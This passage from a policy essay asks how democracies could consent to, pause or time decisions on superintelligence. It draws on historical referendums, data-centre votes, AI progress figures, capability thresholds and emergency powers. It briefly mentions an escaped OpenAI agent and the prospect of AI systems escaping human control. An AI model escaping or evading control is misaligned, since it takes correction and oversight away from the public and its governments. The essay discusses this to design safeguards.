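In March, a judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not force a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Residents then voted to recall a councilman who had approved the project, with 68 percent in favour of the recall, as Common Dreams' *Voters in Missouri City Overwhelmingly Vote to Recall Councilman* (2026) reports. Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member* reports his objection that disagreement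 over one issue shouldn't be enough to unseat him. But the residents had first asked to vote on the issue itself, and a recall was one of the few ways they had left to express their opinion.

In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a rule that the city must hold a vote before creating any special tax district worth $10 million or more. This rule is close to level 4 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues use, as would be a pledge to hold a vote before any company trains an AI model past a stated threshold.

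These votes are weaker evidence about superintelligence. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land and noise, all of which would also apply to a data centre that ran no AI. But AI itself seems to account for some of the opposition. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for a local ban fell sharply when the alternative was a data centre with rules for its AI systems, even though such rules would not reduce noise.

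### Human cloning

Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, and dozens of countries have since banned human cloning. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. Public disgust probably helped, but legislators and scientific bodies made most of the decisions.

Cloning was also fairly easy to give up. A cloned baby would bring its makers little profit and no military advantage, whereas the companies trying to build superintelligence expect enormous profits, and governments fear that a rival will build it first. Restraint in related fields hasn't been perfect either. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. A Chinese court sent him to prison. His experiment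 directly affected a few children, but one developer who ignored a ban on superintelligence could endanger everyone.

### How well the public chose, and where the technology went

The table compares the public decisions.

| Decision | How it compared with expert advice | How people could reverse it | What happened to the technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge allows DNA research, 1977 | Scientists disagreed; the board sided with those in favour but added conditions | The council could tighten the rules or close laboratories | It grew into a major local industry |
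| Austria rejects Zwentendorf, 1978 | Experts disagreed in public | A new law or vote | Neighbouring countries kept building reactors |
| Switzerland rejects a broad genetic ban, 1998 | Voters agreed with most scientists | A new vote | Research continued |
| Switzerland pauses modified crops, 2005 | Voters went against the government's advice; later research found no harm | The pause would end unless Parliament renewed it | Farmers elsewhere grew the crops |
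| Italy rejects new reactors, 2011 | Experts disagreed | A new law | Italy went on importing nuclear electricity from France |
| American towns restrict data centres, 2026 | Mostly local questions, such as water and noise | A new vote or council decision | Companies can look for other sites |

The public was willing to accept some new technologies, since it approved DNA research in Cambridge and protected it in Switzerland. The Cambridge board offers the best evidence of careful judgement, and its members also had the most time to study. The large referendums are harder to interpret because party loyalty, turnout rules and campaign spending all affected them. Together, the cases fit the argument for citizens' assemblies better than the claim that ordinary people cannot understand technical risks.

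Technologies that one public refused often went ahead elsewhere. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took an experiment on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory, because the experiment required stricter containment than Cambridge, Massachusetts, allowed. Austria kept reactors out of its own country, but in 2000 the Czech Republic started a nuclear plant at Temelín, near the Austrian border. More than 900,000 Austrians signed a petition against the plant. They did not get it closed, and still lived with the risk of an accident there.

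But many local refusals can add up. Texas's governor-elect campaigned on a data centre moratorium, and Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. If all those states refused, companies would struggle to move that capacity elsewhere in the country quickly, though they could still build abroad.

### What is different about superintelligence

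A town can avoid the noise of data centres by banning them, but the ban would not protect it from a superintelligent system running in another state. Every country would be exposed to decisions made elsewhere, as Austria is with the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín. Unlike an accident at Temelín, one involving superintelligence could reach every country.

The earlier decisions also left room for correction. Austria could have switched Zwentendorf on a few years later, and Cambridge could have shut a laboratory that broke its rules. An escaped bacterium might have been impossible to recall, however, which makes the DNA dispute the closest parallel to superintelligence. A public that chose badly one time in five might still do quite well with power stations, because it could notice its mistakes and fix most of them. That error rate would be intolerable when deciding whether to build superintelligence.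 Experts would need to be just as reliable, and Castle Bravo shows that they too can miss something important.

Austrians voted on a finished plant that engineers could inspect, and other countries had been running reactors for more than 20 years. The plant was also harmless while it stood idle. A superintelligent system might be dangerous even during training or testing, as OpenAI's escaped agent suggests on a smaller scale. The vote would therefore have to come before anyone had built the system, and voters would have to rely on evidence from weaker models and on forecasts from experts who disagree.

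The Cambridge board was also trying to prevent an accident that nobody had yet seen. It allowed research up to one level of containment and banned anything more dangerous. If the NIH later decided that an experiment needed less containment, the city's own committee still had to approve the change. A public decision on AI could work the same way, allowing systems up to a stated level and requiring new approval to go further. That would require a scale for how dangerous a system is, and OpenAI's suggested yardstick, perplexity, doesn't measure danger.

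## Whether public decisions can keep pace with AI

Recombinant DNA technology changed little during the four months in which the Cambridge review board heard evidence. A board that studied AI from July to November 2026 would have had to keep starting again. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems, rose from 7.78 percent in July to 100 percent by mid-November.

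### How fast AI is improving

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the rules and the goal. Players are scored on how many moves they need compared with people seeing the game for the first time. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored under 1 percent in March.

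Most of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came after the summer. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the best verified scores as 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent at the start of September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports. It needed a special test setup for that score, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*, and scored 70.3 percent on the standard one. The rise from under 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months is still remarkable, although a model can be very good at puzzles and bad at other work. TecStudio also reports users' complaints about the model's failures.

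A better measure is how fast AI companies are improving their models. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

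The estimate changed some prominent forecasts. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it multiplies the pace of progress by about 2^0.8, or 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually everything, which is close to superintelligence.

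Those forecasts have moved a lot in a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found measurable progress running at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. In April, Kokotajlo moved his expected date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that little had changed. Three months later, they inferred from METR's findings a speed-up that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance. A government that had used these forecasts to set a referendum date would have chosen badly in any of those months.

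### How long democracies take

Swiss campaigners have 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures for a constitutional amendment. Parliament then has up to 30 months to consider it, and the vote must normally follow within another ten. These limits add up to 58 months, or nearly five years, without extensions. The table shows how long some actual decisions took.

| Decision | Start | Outcome | Time taken |
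| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss ban on genetic engineering | Signature collection began in May 1992 | Voters rejected it in June 1998 | About 6 years |
| Swiss pause on modified crops | Signature collection began in February 2003 | Voters approved it in November 2005 | About 2 years 9 months |
| Abortion in Ireland | Parliament set up the assembly in July 2016 | Legal services began in January 2019 | About 2 years 6 months |
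| EU AI Act | The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 | The first bans applied in February 2025, and the last high-risk duties are due in August 2028 | Nearly 4 years for the first bans, over 7 for the last duties |

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 pushed back the EU's last date by postponing the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

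Even the quickest of these processes would run well past the end of 2027. If AI keeps improving at twice its earlier pace, it would progress as much in the two and a half years Ireland needed as it did in five years before.

Democracies can act quickly when they have to. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Act on March 19, 2020, and it became law six days later. But Ireland's process took two and a half years, most of it spent on hearings, a parliamentary committee's review, a campaign and the drafting of a law. Without those steps, the vote would have come sooner, but voters would have known less about what they were deciding.

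### Why speed is hardest on referendums

Even a referendum held quickly can come too late, as one in Greece did in 2015. On June 27 the government announced a vote on its creditors' bailout terms, and Greeks voted eight days later. By then the bailout programme had expired, so they were voting on an offer that no longer existed. Sixty-one percent voted no, and about a week later the government accepted terms that were in many ways harsher.

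A question about AI could go out of date even earlier in the voting process. Suppose Swiss campaigners had started collecting signatures in March 2026 for a proposal to halt any model that scored above 50 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A model would have passed that mark in September, a year before the signatures were due.

Legislators can at least change a text while they are working on it. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models such as the ones behind chatbots. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and the EU's legislators added rules for such models before they passed the Act. If the original text had been on a ballot, voters could only have accepted or rejected it without those rules.

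Voters may also get important facts too late. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the report, the company considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. The two versions are consistent because the company's central estimate was just below two. But METR, working from the private figures, calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

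Voters in a September referendum would have had only the public version. METR's findings came out on November 5, and even then Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason for secrecy if the aim is to slow the race, but it means voters must trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the key evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which voters have no power to do.

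Some questions go out of date more slowly. "Should a company need public approval before it builds AI that could escape human control?" would have meant much the same in 2023 as it does now. A referendum could settle a principle like that and leave officials to revise the tests and numbers, although voters would have to trust those officials not to make revisions that defeat the principle.

### What companies may do while the public decides

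A slow public decision can either come too late to prevent superintelligence or delay it, depending on whether developers may build before the public decides. Suppose a developer could build superintelligence in 12 months and the public needs 30 months to decide whether to allow it. If the developer may build in the meantime, the system will have existed for 18 months by the time the public decides. If the developer must wait for approval, the system will arrive in month 42 at the earliest, a delay of 30 months.

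If companies can keep building superintelligence until the public votes, they benefit from delaying the vote, for example through lawsuits over the ballot's wording. If they must wait for the vote, opponents benefit from the same lawsuits and could block superintelligence for years without winning a vote.

When the government does not act, American law sometimes lets a company proceed and sometimes doesn't. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless it acts. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The difference is sensible because a court can break up a merged company, but deaths caused by a drug are irreversible. By that reasoning, developers should need approval before building superintelligence, because it could also do irreversible harm.

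But while developers wait, people who might have lived will die, as Bostrom argues, and a rival country may carry on building. A rule that makes developers wait only at a stated limit causes less delay than a complete halt, and the public still decides before anyone takes the dangerous step past that limit. If the first nine of the 12 months' work fall below the limit, the developer can do them while the public is deciding. It then waits from month 9 to month 30 and, if the answer is yes, finishes in month 33 instead of month 42.

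This only works if someone has fixed the limit beforehand and the public starts deliberating early. Suppose instead that no public process is under way when a developer tells its government that its next model may cross an agreed limit in six weeks. The limit might be one that Altman and Brockman want developers to adopt. Six weeks is far too short for a good referendum, so the government needs another way to keep the matter from being settled by default.

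### Rules that take effect at a threshold

The simplest solution is to pass a law in advance that requires any developer that reaches the limit to stop until it has approval. The government could then use the six weeks to check the developer's report. If the approval process took eight months from the day of the report, the model would wait about six and a half months.

It can be hard to tell when a model has reached the limit. If the limit were 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, for example, the answer could depend on how the test was set up. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup but 99.9 percent when it could keep its earlier reasoning between steps. A developer that wanted to continue would naturally report the lower score.

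A model can also cross a limit after its developer has finished training it. Zeng and colleagues wrote software that made models write a program for each game's rules and test it against what happened in the game. On the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 percent without the software and 95 percent with it, with no change to the model itself. A regulator would therefore have to test a model with the best tools available and leave a margin for better ones.

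The ability to do AI research matters more than the ability to solve puzzles, but tests of it are no easier to design. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that this ability is becoming harder to measure. For example, METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR published the review 16 weeks after July 15. In the six-week example, an equally slow review would arrive ten weeks after the model had crossed the limit.

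Evaluators who already worked inside the company could report much sooner. The law could also make a developer stop when evaluators can't rule out that its model has crossed the limit. Anthropic's policy already has a threshold that can apply before AI has sped up progress. On November 10 the company said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models".

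A rule set in advance fits public consent better than any other fast method, because the public or its representatives can take their time debating the limit. Its main weakness is that they have to choose the limit before they know what a model at that level would be like. Reviewing the limit every year would help.

### Emergency powers and later votes

If no such rule exists, a government can give itself emergency powers with an expiry date, known as a sunset clause. In week five, a minister could use those powers to order the developer in the example to stop for 90 days while legislators decide what to do next.

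Expiry dates are meant to stop temporary measures from becoming permanent, but they don't always work. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It later extended them and made 14 permanent.

For superintelligence, there is also the opposite danger that the 90 days run out while legislators are deadlocked, leaving the developer free to resume building without anyone having decided that it should. A company that expected deadlock would only have to wait. The law could instead keep the pause in force until legislators vote to end it, and require them to vote by a fixed date. A government that disliked AI could still seek one renewal after another, but each renewal would be a public decision for which voters could punish it.

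Switzerland lets the public vote on an emergency law after it has taken effect. Parliament can put such a law into force at once for a limited time. If opponents then collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days, the law lapses a year after parliament passed it unless voters have approved it by then.

Parliament used this procedure for the Covid-19 Act, which took effect in September 2020. Voters approved the Act in June 2021 with 60 percent in favour, and approved changes to it that November and in June 2023, each with about 62 percent. These were real decisions, since a no in the first vote would have ended the Act in September 2021. But the last vote on these emergency powers took place more than a year after Switzerland had lifted its restrictions, when the emergency was largely over.

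The Swiss method works well for a pause on superintelligence. The government could stop the developer in week five and hold a referendum within the year, and voters could end the pause if they disliked it. The method would not work for permission to build, because if the government let the developer cross the limit and voters said no nine months later, the system might already have escaped control or spread to other countries. An emergency power should therefore allow a government to stop a developer, but not to approve its plans before a public vote.

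### Standing assemblies and Landemore's three tiers

A referendum still takes months to prepare, and the government may want public advice before then. An ordinary citizens' assembly would spend most of the six weeks finding members, whereas a standing assembly already has them. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members are drawn by lot and serve for 18 months. They choose subjects and call larger assemblies to study them.

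A standing assembly on AI could learn how evaluators test models before anyone reported a problem. When a developer's report arrived, members could question the company and its critics over two or three weekends and give their advice by week six. But lobbyists would know who the members were. Members would also learn much more about AI than the public they represent, which would help their judgement but make them less typical. Replacing a third of them every six months would limit both problems.

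In August 2026 Landemore proposed a global process with three tiers that would work at different speeds. In the first, chatbots would ask huge numbers of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and AI models would combine the answers into a draft within months. In the second, AI would facilitate online discussions of the draft among people from many countries. The third and slowest tier would consist of local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, and a global assembly that could ratify or replace the earlier results. If time ran out, the world would at least have the first draft.

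The first tier is fast because the companies already have the users. Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, and that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. A smaller precedent for the second tier is the online deliberation Meta held in 2022 for nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries.

Landemore acknowledges faults in the first tier. Chatbot users may not represent humanity, and it would be hard to see how a model had turned their answers into a draft. The models may also have values of their own. The Economist compared 25 models with people surveyed in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any country surveyed. Landemore proposes having several models argue with one another and leave a record, though a few companies would still control them all.

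In the six-week example, a company could probably survey its users in time, but it would be using its own product to ask them whether it should be allowed to go ahead, so nobody should treat the result as permission. The first tier would be more useful now, before any developer has reported anything, for finding out where people think the limit should be. Even a good draft would not be binding, so a government would have to write the limit into law.

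### Dividing the work by urgency

Several groups can share the work in those six weeks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks that people often treat as one under the name AI governance. The table applies these tasks to the example.

| Task | When | Who |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say what society values and how much risk it will accept | Before any developer reports a problem | A citizens' assembly |
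| Find out what the model can do | As soon as the report arrives | Technical experts |
| Choose an emergency response | Before week six | Officials, within bounds that an assembly helped to set beforehand |
| Judge whether officials acted legitimately | Afterwards | A citizens' assembly |

Assemblies are poor at the second task because they lack the technical knowledge and some of the evidence may be too dangerous to share with them. In the third, limits set in advance let officials act quickly while still restricting what they can do. An assembly might decide, for example, that officials may stop a developer for up to six months but may not seize its models for military use.

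Once the developer has stopped, deciding whether to let it cross the limit is a separate task and no longer an emergency. The decision is mostly about how much risk to accept, so it resembles the first task more than the third, and officials have no special claim to make it alone. How long the public can take depends on what rivals are doing. If they have also stopped, there is time for an assembly followed by a referendum. If a foreign rival is six months behind and still building, an Irish-style process would take too long, and the best available form of consent might be advice from a standing assembly and a vote in the legislature.
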